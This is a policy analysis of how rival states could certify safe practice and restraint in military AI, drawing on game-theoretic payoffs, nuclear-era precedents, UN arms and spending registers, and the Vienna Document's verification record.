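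A scheme for rivals would need a forum that all of them can tolerate. China has generally favoured the UN for AI governance and did not oppose the 2025 resolution, but the United States and Russia did. UNIDIR may be more acceptable, because it does research and hosts discussions without making rules. Its new centre on AI, peace and security has received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News. In October 2026 the centre was preparing to open a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers, though Geiss was vague about what it would do.

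## Certifying safe practice and certifying restraint

People who disagree about certificates often have different promises in mind. A government might certify a safety practice, such as testing, that makes a weapon reliable and controllable for its own user. Or it might certify restraint, which means giving up a capability or use that would have brought it an advantage. States usually have their own reasons to keep safety promises but are tempted to cheat on promises of restraint.

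### Why the payoffs differ

Suppose a state is about to field a drone that searches for tanks. Testing the drone costs 2 and prevents accidents that would cost 5, so the state gains 3 by testing. It gains another 4 if its rival eases off, for instance by delaying a new air defence system. The state's payoffs are:

| | Rival eases off | Rival stays on guard |
|---|---|---|
| State tests the drone | 7 | 3 |
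| State skips the tests | 4 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the state is better off testing, so it doesn't need an inspector to make it keep its promise.

Now suppose the state promises to have no such drone. It loses 3 by giving the drone up and again gains 4 if the rival eases off. A hidden drone would be worth an extra 2 against a rival that had lowered its defences.

| | Rival eases off | Rival stays on guard |
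|---|---|---|
| State gives up the drone | 1 | −3 |
| State keeps it secretly | 6 | 0 |

An honest deal gives the state a payoff of 1, compared with 0 for no deal. Cheating after the rival had eased off would add another 5. If exposure would lower its payoff by 20, the rival needs at least a 25% chance of catching the state to deter it from cheating.

Self-interest makes a claim of safe practice more likely to be true, but it doesn't make the certificate better evidence. A careless state that skips the tests still gains 4 if its rival eases off, so it would sign too. The rival's confidence comes mostly from already knowing, before it sees the certificate, that few armies want unreliable weapons. In the earlier model of belief, this knowledge raises the rival's starting estimate. The certificate can still add detail, such as which weapons the state tests and under what conditions.

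### Haste, and weapons that work too well

A race changes these payoffs. If testing delays the drone and the delay lowers the state's payoffs from testing by 4, to 3 and −1, the state does better to skip the tests. It still wants the rival to think that it ran them, so it has the same temptation to cheat as a state that promised restraint. Individual officials may feel pressure to skip tests even when the state would gain from testing. A programme manager who misses a deadline suffers for it immediately, while an accident may happen years later under a different manager.

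A certificate may also worry a rival. An army that fears its drones will hit its own troops may keep the drones in storage, and successful tests could persuade it to send them to the front. A certificate that the drones had passed would then warn the rival of a more usable weapon. The rival benefits if a drone never attacks without authority, stays inside its assigned area and stops when told to, but not if it is good at telling a tank from a decoy. The same test programme may well cover all of these, so a certificate that the drone "passed its tests" would both reassure and alarm the rival.

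### Nuclear locks

The locks the United States put on its nuclear weapons in the 1960s raised both problems. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded device that makes a weapon useless to anyone who steals it or tries to fire it without authority (Feaver, 2017). In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy decided to buy PALs for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those US forces held.

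Kennedy was mainly protecting the United States. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, Washington wanted to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". But the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the codes for similar locks on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the United States could truthfully have certified that the missiles had locks, even though the locks would not have stopped anyone who knew about the zeros.

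The locks also made it easier to deploy weapons. Kennedy had halted the dispersal of nuclear weapons to NATO allies in Europe until plans for the locks were under way. For Moscow, the locks reduced the risk of a rogue launch but also helped the United States deploy more warheads in Europe.

Even so, American officials were willing to let the Soviet Union learn about the locks. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech at the University of Michigan, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would take similar precautions. A rogue Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, and McNaughton could explain the idea of a lock without revealing its codes or circuits. The Soviet Union later had locks of its own, though it is unclear how much they owed to American disclosures. It is also unclear whether Soviet officials believed that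 American weapons were as secure as McNaughton implied.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the locks as a precedent for AI, because it may again be in the United States' own interest to make its competitors safer. But help with AI safety might also make Chinese AI more capable. RAND therefore suggests that it may be safer to discuss topics such as risk management protocols and incident reporting than to cooperate on technical work. A certificate of safe practice could cover these topics without giving a rival much technical help.

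### The warhead-safety exchanges

Better evidence about belief comes from the 1990s, when American and Russian weapons engineers discussed warhead safety in person. Under a December 1994 agreement between their governments, they exchanged technical information on keeping warheads safe and secure. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023) collects the participants' recollections. Lev Ryabev, a senior Russian nuclear official, thought both countries had to benefit, because there would be suspicion if only one did.

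Both governments were reluctant at first to let weapons engineers discuss the safety of actual warheads. In an interview for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), John Ruminer, an engineer at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said trust had grown over five to seven years of less sensitive exchanges.

In June 2000, Ruminer led an American delegation to Sarov, a closed Russian weapons city, for a workshop on dismantling warheads safely. The Americans described a solvent that could remove explosives stuck to other warhead parts, and the Russian specialists called this a gift. Ruminer left confident that Russian safety procedures were as rigorous as American ones, even in their paperwork. This is direct evidence that an expert from a rival state believed a claim about safety. But he had discussed the work in detail with the people who did it, which told him far more than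 a signed certificate would have.

In 2000 the two governments also widened the agreement to cover warhead dismantlement, and the laboratories began to develop ways for each country to monitor the other's work. Paul White of Los Alamos recalled that they ran dozens of workshops, exchanges and projects, but that the governments never used the techniques in practice. Rodion Voznyuk, a Russian weapons scientist, remembered "transparency" and "arms control" becoming part of the programme. Such work required specific details, and the authorities rejected it. Several Americans also thought that moving beyond safety and security had hurt the programme. The agreement expired in 2005.

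The contrast is useful because many of the same people and laboratories worked on both subjects. Their governments let them share safety procedures but were much less willing to use methods that could have shown whether the other side was really dismantling its warheads. However, participants also blamed the programme's decline on disputes over legal liability, tighter Russian security and too many unrelated projects. American money had helped attract Russian institutes in the early years, when they badly needed it. The participants were also judging their own work.

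Hecker (2023) notes in *Epilogue* that Russia's nuclear complex had no serious accidents and that nobody stole a nuclear weapon. This record is consistent with Ruminer's impression, although the safety exchanges were only one possible reason for the record.

Cooperation on safety also became tied to demands for capabilities. Russian officials thought Washington had promised them fast computers during the two countries' talks on maintaining their warheads without nuclear tests. The State and Commerce departments prohibited the transfer, and this remained a sore point for years. A state that offered to help a rival test its military AI could face similar demands for chips or software.

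A common interest in safety may not be enough even to keep officials talking. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has derailed official US–Chinese engagement on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries still met unofficially in July 2026 at a centre outside Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

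States have sometimes practised restraint on a large scale without verification. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service and destroy many of them. He challenged the Soviet Union to do the same, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded on 5 October with similar pledges. Bush and Russian President Boris Yeltsin each made further pledges in January 1992. None of these pledges was part of a treaty or provided for inspections.

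Some of the results were easy to see. Koch (2012), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, describes how crews at 11 American bases moved their bombers out of the areas where they had stood ready to take off on 28 September. By that evening, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bombers were on alert. In a separate policy brief with the same title, Koch notes that the US nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. According to NTI, the initiatives led the two countries to withdraw perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for use in battle.

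Both governments had less to lose by complying than the drone example assumes, so their incentive to cheat was weaker than the payoffs for restraint suggest. Tactical weapons in Europe had lost much of their purpose as the Cold War ended, and those in a disintegrating Soviet Union might have fallen into the wrong hands. Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow's reasons for responding closely matched Washington's. A government that sees a weapon as a liability gains by giving it up, so it has little reason to break its promise. If a state renounces an AI weapon, its rival should therefore consider how much the state still wanted it.

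The less visible pledges led to a long dispute. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official, said that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the initiatives had been gestures of goodwill and created no obligations. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy listed the 1991 initiatives among the commitments Russia was violating. Neither government could prove its case because they had never agreed on a baseline count or a way to check warheads in storage.

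The United States also kept the means to reverse part of its withdrawal. Sokov and Potter recount that civilian officials at the Pentagon insisted on storing many of the nuclear warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles, which the United States did not decide to retire until 2010. This did not break Bush's pledge, because he had said that some weapons would remain in storage for a future crisis. But Moscow could not assume that withdrawn warheads had been destroyed.

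UNIDIR (2026) includes the initiatives among its case studies of unilateral arms control. It argues that such measures usually lack cooperative monitoring, but are quicker and more flexible than treaties and can help revive stalled talks. According to Fujimoto and Benz, New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Unilateral measures may matter more as a result.

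### Missiles without targets

In January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that by the end of May their countries would stop aiming strategic nuclear missiles at each other. Neither side could check which targets were in the other's guidance computers, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. Bruce Blair and two colleagues wrote in *Scientific American* in 1997 that retargeting would take only seconds. They also argued that a Russian missile fired by accident would automatically switch back to its main wartime target. If so, the agreement did not even make an accidental Russian launch less dangerous.

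Neither country gave up much by detargeting, although it sounds like restraint. In the drone example, this would mean that what a state gives up by complying falls from 3 to almost nothing. Each government could easily keep such a promise, but its rival had no good reason to lower its defences in return. Promises about AI could be just as easy to reverse. A state might certify that its drones run only in a mode that requires human approval for each attack. If an operator can change the mode with one setting, the rival still has to prepare for drones that attack without approval.

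### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

In a 2022 paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement by Biden and Xi in Peru in November 2024 was narrower, and affirmed the need for human control over the decision itself. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports an incoming attack, no person checks the report, and a president orders retaliation. This would be consistent with the 2024 statement because a human made the decision, but would probably breach the 2022 promise because the system informed that decision without human involvement.

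Both statements are mainly claims about safe practice, since few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war or take over their most important decision. But a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might want a system that could retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for this purpose in the 1980s, though by most accounts it still relied on officers in a bunker to order the launch. For a state with this fear, promising human control involves some restraint. The 2022 text may require more restraint, since fast automated warning could be useful even to a government that would never automate the launch.

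Outsiders would probably not see a breach of either statement. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer or a program passes on the launch order. A rival might find out through a leak, a software contract or messages intercepted during an exercise. A gradual loss of control would be even harder to identify. A president who had only a few minutes to decide and only an AI system's assessment to go on would still formally be in charge. Neither statement specifies how much time or independent information a human needs to exercise control.

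The United States reaffirmed the 2022 commitment in almost the same words when it endorsed the Seoul blueprint in September 2024. The Trump administration's NSPM-11 does not publicly repeat it, though Congress's own policy still stands. The United States and China appear not to have jointly reaffirmed the Biden-Xi statement since Biden left office in January 2025. Neither government has publicly withdrawn it, so a rival has to guess whether it still applies. A yearly certificate would require each government to repeat the commitment or visibly drop it.

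### How to test whether rivals believe safety claims more

A rival's actions are an unreliable guide to what it believes, because it risks more by acting on some claims than on others. In the earlier model, the rival had to be more than 80% sure before easing off, because it stood to lose four times as much as it could gain. If the possible loss only equaled the possible gain, it would need to be more than 50% sure. Rivals often risk little by accepting a claim about safety. A rival might therefore act on a safety claim it thinks is 60% likely to be true while ignoring a claim of restraint it thinks is 75% likely.

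A fair test would compare how confident the same analysts were in each kind of claim by the same government. US intelligence files from the 1990s may contain such a comparison, since Russia was making claims about both the safety of its warheads and the withdrawal of its tactical weapons. The analysts would need to have had similar access to evidence about each. Otherwise, they might have been more confident about safety only because engineers like Ruminer had visited Sarov.

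Researchers could also run an experiment with serving or former officials from rival states. Each official would read a certificate from the same country about the same drone, with only one sentence varied. Half would read that every drone had passed tests of its safeguards against unintended attacks, and the others that the country had given up a version that selects its own targets. Each would then estimate the chance that the certificate was true. If the estimates were higher for the safety claim, and the gap shrank when officials learned that the country was rushing to field the drone, the results would support the explanation based on self-interest. If the estimates were similar for both claims, the officials' view of the certifying government would probably matter more than what it had certified.

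## What states report about arms and military spending at the United Nations

A certificate scheme would depend on states filing complete answers every year. Two voluntary UN schemes show how well states do this with more familiar military information. Governments report their arms imports and exports to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, and their defence spending to the UN Report on Military Expenditures. Nobody visits them to check the answers, whereas European states can make such visits to check some of the military data they exchange.

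### The Register of Conventional Arms

Iraq had built up a large army with imported weapons before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. In December 1991 the UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms, partly so that other states would notice a similar build-up sooner. Each year, the UN asks governments how many major weapons they imported and exported in the previous calendar year, and which countries they traded with. The Register has seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. Armed drones count as aircraft or helicopters. Since 2003 states have also been able to report small arms, mainly to help combat illicit trafficking.

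A state that traded no major weapons should file a nil return, so that others can tell it apart from a state that did not report. If it expects no such trade for three years, it can file a "rolling" nil return valid for that period, according to UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026). Eight of the 69 reports that UNODA counted in 2024 were nil returns.

Readers can cross-check the reports because every transfer has two parties. If one state reports exporting 20 tanks to another, the second should report importing 20 tanks from the first. If the reports don't match, other governments can ask both states about that specific transfer. A mismatch doesn't show which state is wrong, and it may have an innocent cause. For example, the exporter may have counted the tanks when they left the factory in December, and the importer when they arrived in January.

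States may also report the weapons they hold and those they buy from their own factories. No second party can confirm these figures, and far fewer states provide them. In 2024, 15 states reported their holdings and only five reported purchases from national production. China, India and Russia all reported their transfers for 2021 but not their holdings or domestic purchases. One reason so few states report these figures is that the UN only invites them from states "in a position to do so". This part of the Register most resembles a report on AI oversight, because only the reporting government has the information.

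### The Report on Military Expenditures

The General Assembly set up the spending report in 1980, in a resolution on reducing military budgets, to give states comparable figures for negotiating cuts. Those cuts did not happen, and the report became a confidence-building measure instead (United Nations, 2010). It is now meant to make military activity more predictable and conflict less likely.

Governments can choose how much to disclose about their military spending. The standardized form is a large table that divides spending by branch of the armed forces and by purpose, such as personnel, operations, procurement, and research and development. A simplified form has fewer lines. States have also been able to report a single total since a group of experts recommended this option in 2017. States with no armed forces can file a nil return.

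The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) reproduces states' returns for fiscal 2024. Australia used the standardized form, the longest one, but put all A$14.1 billion of its equipment procurement under "other", so a reader can't tell how much it spent on aircraft or ammunition. The form also has no line for software. It combines development, testing and evaluation in one figure, so even a complete return wouldn't show how much a state spends on testing its AI weapons.

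The UN does not check the military spending figures that states report. UNODA's *Military Expenditures* explains that publishing them encourages others to verify and analyse them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) can do so because it makes its own estimates, partly from national budget documents.

### How many states file

Participation in both schemes fell far below its peak and has since partly recovered. The table's figures up to 2023 come mostly from two editions of a SIPRI yearbook chapter by Wezeman and Wezeman, *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*, and the later figures come from the UN. Totals differ slightly between sources because some reports arrive late.

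| Year of filing | Reports to the Register | Reports on spending |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | Over 110 a year | 81 at the peak, for spending in 2001 |
| 2021 | 41, the lowest ever | 43 |
| 2022 | 56 | 36 |
| 2023 | 70 | 62 |
| 2024 | 71 | 57 |
| 2025 | 75 | 62 |

Reporting on military spending fell even lower, to only 30 returns for one of the years between 2017 and 2021. By late August 2026, UN records held 72 Register reports on arms transfers in 2025. About two in five of the UN's 193 members now report to the Register, and about one in three report their military spending.

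The two schemes differ much more in how much of the arms trade or military spending they cover. UNODA estimates that the Register captures about 90% of the world's arms trade by volume, because the largest exporters file fairly consistently. The estimate is probably too high for any year in which a major exporter does not file. Russia, then the second-largest exporter, did not file in 2023.

The spending report covers much less. The 36 states that had reported for 2021 by the end of 2022 accounted for only 20% of world military spending. The United States, China, Russia, India and Britain were missing from the UN's 2025 list. The first three accounted for 51% of world spending in 2025, according to Reuters' *Global military spending rises 2.9% despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* (2026), so the scheme can't cover half of it without them. An AI scheme could likewise attract a hundred certificates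 without the United States and China learning anything about each other.

Making reports compulsory helps only sometimes. The Arms Trade Treaty requires its parties to report their arms imports and exports, and 68 of the 110 states that owed a report for 2021 had filed one by the end of 2022. In the Americas, 17 states belong to a convention that requires similar reports, but the only filing on public record from 2015 to 2022 is Chile's in 2021.

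### Omissions and mismatches

Comparing two states' reports works only if both have filed. For transfers in 2022, nine of the ten largest exporters reported, but only six of the ten largest importers did. Saudi Arabia has never reported to the Register, and Egypt has reported once.

The American report for 2022 listed 44 combat aircraft delivered to seven countries. Wezeman and Wezeman compared it with other public sources and found at least 17 more, of which 12 had gone to Qatar. Qatar didn't file a report that year, so nobody could have found those 12 by comparing the two governments' reports. The American report for 2020 left out all F-35 fighters, though SIPRI estimates that the United States delivered 50 to nine states. The United States was hardly trying to hide these sales, since the buyers and the manufacturer publicise them.

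Other errors also look like carelessness. Italy reported sending 11,448 armoured combat vehicles to the United States in 2021, a number that does not correspond to any actual or planned American import. Italy also omitted five F-35s for the Netherlands and two combat aircraft for Kuwait. Britain reported exporting a replica of a 1940s German tank to a museum, but gave no detailed description of more than 600 missiles.

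Honest mistakes make deliberate lies harder to identify. If reports from friendly governments contain errors of this size, a mismatch in a rival's report is weak evidence that the rival meant to deceive.

The reports can still give outsiders new information. China's return for 2021 included figures, not available in other open sources, for armoured vehicles exported to several African states, and Türkiye disclosed new details of sales to Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates. But SIPRI's *Transparency in Arms Procurement* concluded in 2020 that the schemes contained too little information to assess fully how any region was arming, partly because few participants gave comprehensive answers.

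Groups of government experts review the Register every few years. The 2022 group discussed low participation, the narrow range of weapons covered and the UN's own failure to use the data, but recommended only marginal changes to the category descriptions. Some of its members came from states that filed reports rarely or irregularly. A new group of 19 experts met in 2024 and 2025, and in December 2025 the General Assembly adopted the changes in scope that the group had recommended. But the Assembly left reports on holdings and national production voluntary, for states "in a position" to provide them.

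### China's record

China filed reports in the Register's early years but stopped in 1998 because the United States had listed its arms deliveries to Taiwan. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China and saw the entries as treating it like a separate state. China returned in 2007, after the American entries had stopped. A state can therefore leave a reporting scheme over a political dispute, as China did, without having anything new to hide. Bringing it back may also make the record less complete, since the Register no longer covered the American exports Beijing would most want to know about.

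Since then China has participated fairly regularly, though its reports don't identify the models it sells. They give the number of armoured vehicles it exported, for example, but not how capable the vehicles were.

China's record on spending is less consistent. It joined that scheme in 2007 but did not report for 2018, 2019 or 2022, and filed late for 2020. It was also absent from the UN's list in 2025. Its government still publishes a defence budget at home, so outsiders can compare an official total with other estimates.

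China's official military spending for 2019 was about 1,213 billion yuan, while SIPRI, using a method it revised in 2021, estimated 1,660 billion, or 37% more. SIPRI applies a common definition of military spending and adds items that China budgets elsewhere, such as the paramilitary People's Armed Police, the coast guard, payments to retired soldiers, and some military research. Much of the gap therefore reflects different definitions of military spending, and can be documented largely from China's own published accounts. SIPRI must estimate other items, particularly research. Its old method had put the 2019 total at 1,803 billion yuan, so changing the method alone lowered the estimate by 8%.

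A rival reading a Chinese spending report would therefore know roughly how far to adjust it. Outsiders have no comparable basis for adjusting a report on AI oversight. If a state reports that it reviewed 10 AI weapons last year, they have no budget line or independent estimate from which to judge whether 12 or 50 weapons needed review.

### What a register of military AI could cross-check

States could submit their policies on military AI to a register and list the weapons they had given a legal review. Exports would be the easiest part to check. Suppose one state sells 40 armed drones to another and lists them as semi-autonomous, meaning that an operator selects every target. If the buyer lists the same drones as autonomous, either the two governments define autonomy differently or the buyer has changed the software, and other states could ask which is true. If the buyer listed a legal review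 of the drones and the seller did not, they could also ask the seller why.

Readers could check a state's registered policy against its published laws and look for weapons missing from the list. If Ukrainian engineers recovered a drone that could select its own targets, and its manufacturer's government had registered no such weapon, that government would need to explain the omission. It could answer that the feature was switched off and an operator always selected the targets, and the wreckage might not disprove this.

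The existing UN Register of Conventional Arms would be little help in showing whether a weapon needs human approval to attack. It counts an armed drone as an aircraft, whatever software the drone runs. An army could buy 40 drones that need an operator's approval for each attack, then remove that requirement with a software update, and the buyer's and seller's reports would still match.

Most of what matters about oversight involves no second party whose report could be compared with the state's own. A ministry that builds a weapon for its own forces, for example, has no customer to file one. A register, like a certificate, could therefore show that a review took place but not how thorough it was.

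Partial checks would remain even here. An ally that operates the same weapon might have seen the test data, and an American entry could be checked against the Pentagon's reports to Congress. But secrecy would often keep a rival from learning that an entry was wrong.

### Fatigue and concealment

Defenders of voluntary reporting attribute most missing reports to tired officials and short-staffed ministries, and the evidence for this is good. The United States missed the 2022 deadline for the Register because of staffing problems and filed the following year. It has not filed a spending report since its report for 2015, though its defence budget is among the most detailed in the world. SIPRI found that 148 of the 168 states whose spending it tried to estimate for 2022 had published their budgets in official sources. DW's *More transparency in sub-Saharan military spending* (2018) reported that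 45 of 47 states in sub-Saharan Africa published spending figures at home, yet UNODA received no spending reports from Africa in 2024.

Making the paperwork easier has also helped. Since 2022, states that report under the Arms Trade Treaty have been able to tick a box that sends the same report to the Register. They ticked it on 31 of 80 treaty reports for 2021 and on 41 of 70 for 2025. The number of states filing to the Register rose from 41 to 56 in the first year this was possible, and Wezeman and Wezeman consider the box a significant reason. A government that wanted to hide its arms trade would not have started reporting just because it became easier. For military spending, UNODA's *Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) asks states for whatever they can provide, including a single total or a report in a format they already use for another organisation.

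States also leave gaps in their reporting for reasons other than fatigue. Russia filed to the Register in mid-2022, several months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but in 2023 it did not report to either UN scheme. Its officials knew how to fill in the form, so the war is a more likely reason than fatigue. In October 2025, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, a Russian delegate still called the Register one of the key mechanisms for transparency, while opposing attempts to widen its scope. A state may also deliberately leave out parts of its report, for example by reporting its exports every year but never its own stocks.

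If fatigue is common, though, a rival learns little from a missing report. In the earlier model, the rival thought there was a 60% chance that a state's oversight was real. Suppose 40% of states with real oversight file a report and 30% of those without it do. A missing report would then lower the rival's estimate only to about 56%. If 95% of states with real oversight filed and the rate for the others stayed at 30%, the estimate would fall to about 10%. Easy forms and reminders from the secretariat could therefore make a missing report more informative, though they would not make the reports themselves more truthful.

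The remedies that worked for arms reports may be harder to apply to AI. The tick box saves effort because treaty members have already counted their imports and exports in the same categories, and most finance ministries have already published a defence budget. Few governments have a public list of AI weapon reviews. Even officials who wanted to report honestly would first have to decide what counts as an AI weapon, collect records from several services and remove anything secret.

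## The Vienna Document: military data checked by visits

The UN publishes states' reports on their arms without sending anyone to check them. European states went further with the Vienna Document, which lets foreign officers visit some of the military units a government has reported. Its record helps show how much a modest right to visit adds to a report.

The Vienna Document is an agreement among the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia, the United States and Canada. It is a political commitment, not a treaty. The first version dates from 1990. The current one, the *Vienna Document 2011*, covers forces in Europe and Central Asia, but not in North America or in Russia east of the Urals.

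### What states must report and allow

| Procedure | What other states get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Annual exchange | A list of forces and major equipment, unit by unit | Due by 15 December for the following year |
| Evaluation visit | A check on one reported unit | One a year for every 60 units reported, up to 15; five days' notice; one working day |
| Inspection | A search of an area for large military activities | Three a year, at most one from the same state; 36 hours' notice; 48 hours in the area |
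| Notification | Details of a large exercise in advance | From 9,000 troops or 250 tanks; 42 days ahead |
| Observation | An invitation to watch a larger exercise | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Questions about unusual activity | An explanation of troop movements that worry another state | Reply due within 48 hours |

In the annual exchange, a state gives the location and peacetime strength of each brigade or regiment, and how many tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces and helicopters it has. Other states check this information through evaluation visits. They use separate inspections to find out whether a state is holding a large exercise that it has not announced.

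The rules have a large gap. If commanders call an exercise without warning their own troops, the state doesn't have to give 42 days' notice. It must notify the other states when the exercise starts, and it has to invite observers only if the exercise is large enough and lasts more than 72 hours.

### One visit from request to report

Suppose a state has reported that a tank brigade has 41 tanks at a barracks, and a second state wants to check. The second state sends a request naming the brigade at least five days before its officers arrive. The host must answer within 48 hours. It can reply that the brigade is unavailable, but only five times a year and for no more than 30 days in total.

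When the visitors arrive, the commander briefs them on the brigade's personnel and equipment. An escort can then take them to see the tanks where the brigade normally keeps them. The host may close sensitive buildings and equipment to them, so they might count the tanks without looking inside one. Afterwards the visiting state sends a report to all the other members. If the host had declared 41 tanks and the visitors saw only 30, it would have to explain the difference to all of them.

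With one visit for every 60 units, a false entry about a single unit will probably go undetected. Suppose a state reports 600 units and receives ten visits a year. If visitors choose units at random, they have less than a 2% chance of reaching the one false entry. If 60 of the 600 entries are false, they have about a 65% chance of reaching at least one. The visits therefore do more to deter widespread falsification than to expose a single false entry, although visitors can improve their odds by using intelligence to choose which units to visit.

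In a typical year before the pandemic, members carried out more than 100 inspections and evaluation visits. Some hosts showed inspectors more than the document required. In December 2021, Russian inspectors spent two days at American bases in Bavaria, according to U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *U.S. hosts Russia for a Vienna Document 2011 specified area inspection* (2021). They heard briefings from a cavalry regiment, an artillery brigade and a helicopter brigade. They also flew over two training areas, according to the Kaiserslautern American, a newspaper for the US military community in Germany.

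The quotas can run out when other states most want to inspect. In 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea, a Russian defence official said that other states had used up their inspections in Russia for the year, according to a Reuters report carried by Ynetnews. By October 2014, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification visits to Ukraine, but only 11 had taken part in five visits to Russia, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*. Ukraine had asked for foreign observers, but they could not enter the areas it had lost.

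### Zapad 2017

The best-known dispute over the thresholds concerns Zapad 2017, an exercise that Russia and Belarus held that September. They announced 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than the number that would have required them to invite observers. Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* breaks this down into 7,200 Belarusian troops, 3,000 Russians in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia. Belarus gave the total in its formal notice to the OSCE. Russia declined to give notice of the exercise, according to NATO (2017).

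Outside estimates were much higher. *Zapad 2017*, published in an Australian think tank's The Strategist, used public information to estimate that about 48,000 troops took part. A Carnegie Endowment paper cites a similar total, with about 23,000 of those troops in the areas officially set aside for the exercise. It also cites an estimate of 45,000 by the American analyst Michael Kofman. Even 23,000 troops would be well over the threshold if they belonged to a single exercise.

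The main loophole is that the threshold applies to troops in the same exercise under one command, so a state can divide a large exercise into several smaller ones on paper. *Zapad-2017*, from the British defence institute RUSI, calls this a standard Russian trick. It also cites Kavkaz-2008, an earlier exercise for which Russia announced 8,000 troops beforehand, but official Russian sources later gave 15,000.

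Western governments made mistakes too. Some reports before Zapad predicted 75,000 to 100,000 Russian troops, and the German defence minister repeated the higher figure. The Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2017* calls this figure greatly exaggerated, but also rejects Russia's claim that it had stayed below the threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Russia's silence encouraged the alarmist estimates. Observers with proper access could have corrected those estimates, so keeping observers away may have harmed Russia as well.

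A scheme for military AI that required visits only for certain systems would have a similar problem. A government could split one targeting system into several programs that each fell outside the definition, just as a general can split one exercise into several.

### The requests of February 2022

In early January 2022, while its forces were massing near Ukraine, Russia stopped accepting inspections and evaluation visits. It blamed the COVID-19 pandemic (Rosa Hernández, *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange*, 2023). Russia's neighbours could still ask it for explanations.

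The first request came on 9 February, when Lithuania, on behalf of itself, Latvia and Estonia, asked Belarus about Union Resolve 2022, a joint exercise that had brought Russian troops to Belarus. The three states wanted to know how many troops and major weapons were taking part, which units they came from, and when the Russians would go home.

Belarus replied on 11 February and attended a meeting with the Baltic states on 14 February, but did not give the numbers. The dispute then went to all the members. The OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022) records Belarus's claims that the exercise was below the thresholds and that some of the Russian units were outside the exercise, helping to protect the border. The United States did not find this credible. It estimated that Russia had moved about 30,000 troops into Belarus, and a Belarusian general had said in January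 that almost all his country's armed forces would take part.

Belarus had also refused a Latvian inspection because of the pandemic, although it was holding a huge exercise at the time. It invited Latvia and Lithuania to observe the final phase, from 18 to 20 February. Lithuania welcomed the invitation but said voluntary gestures could not replace the agreed procedures, which give the host less freedom to choose what visitors see.

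Ukraine sent its own request to Russia on 11 February. It asked for the purpose, location and end date of Russia's military activities near the border and in Crimea, and for details of the units and equipment involved. Foreign Minister Dmytro Kuleba said Russia had failed to respond. But his ministry's spokesman said, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne, that Russia had sent a reply accusing Ukraine of misconduct and denying that the procedure applied. Russia described the request as an attempt to distract attention from Ukraine's own forces, in an account reposted by Embassy Life.

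Ukraine then asked for a meeting, which 44 states attended on 15 February. Russia stayed away, and its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said it was not conducting any significant activity that it had to report, according to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*.

Russia also missed the final step, a meeting of all members on 18 February. According to the record of the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), Ukraine estimated that 126,500 to 150,000 Russian troops were near its border and in Crimea. The EU asked Russia to host a visit to the areas concerned, and other members recommended ways to calm the situation. On 20 February, Belarus announced that the Russian troops would stay after the exercise. Four days later Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus.

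### Russia's withdrawal from the data exchange

Russia stopped taking part in the annual exchange soon afterwards. On 16 January 2023, Konstantin Gavrilov, head of its arms control delegation in Vienna, wrote that Russia would not provide data for that year, according to European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023). He blamed the Czech Republic, which had stopped applying the document to Russia, and Ukraine, which had said it would not take part in the 2023 exchange. He argued that any data Russia shared with the other members would reach those two countries.

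The exchange continued without Russia, whose army most worried the other members. By February 2023, 50 states had filed their data on time and four, including Ukraine, had filed late, according to an official who spoke to Rosa Hernández. Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had not filed for years.

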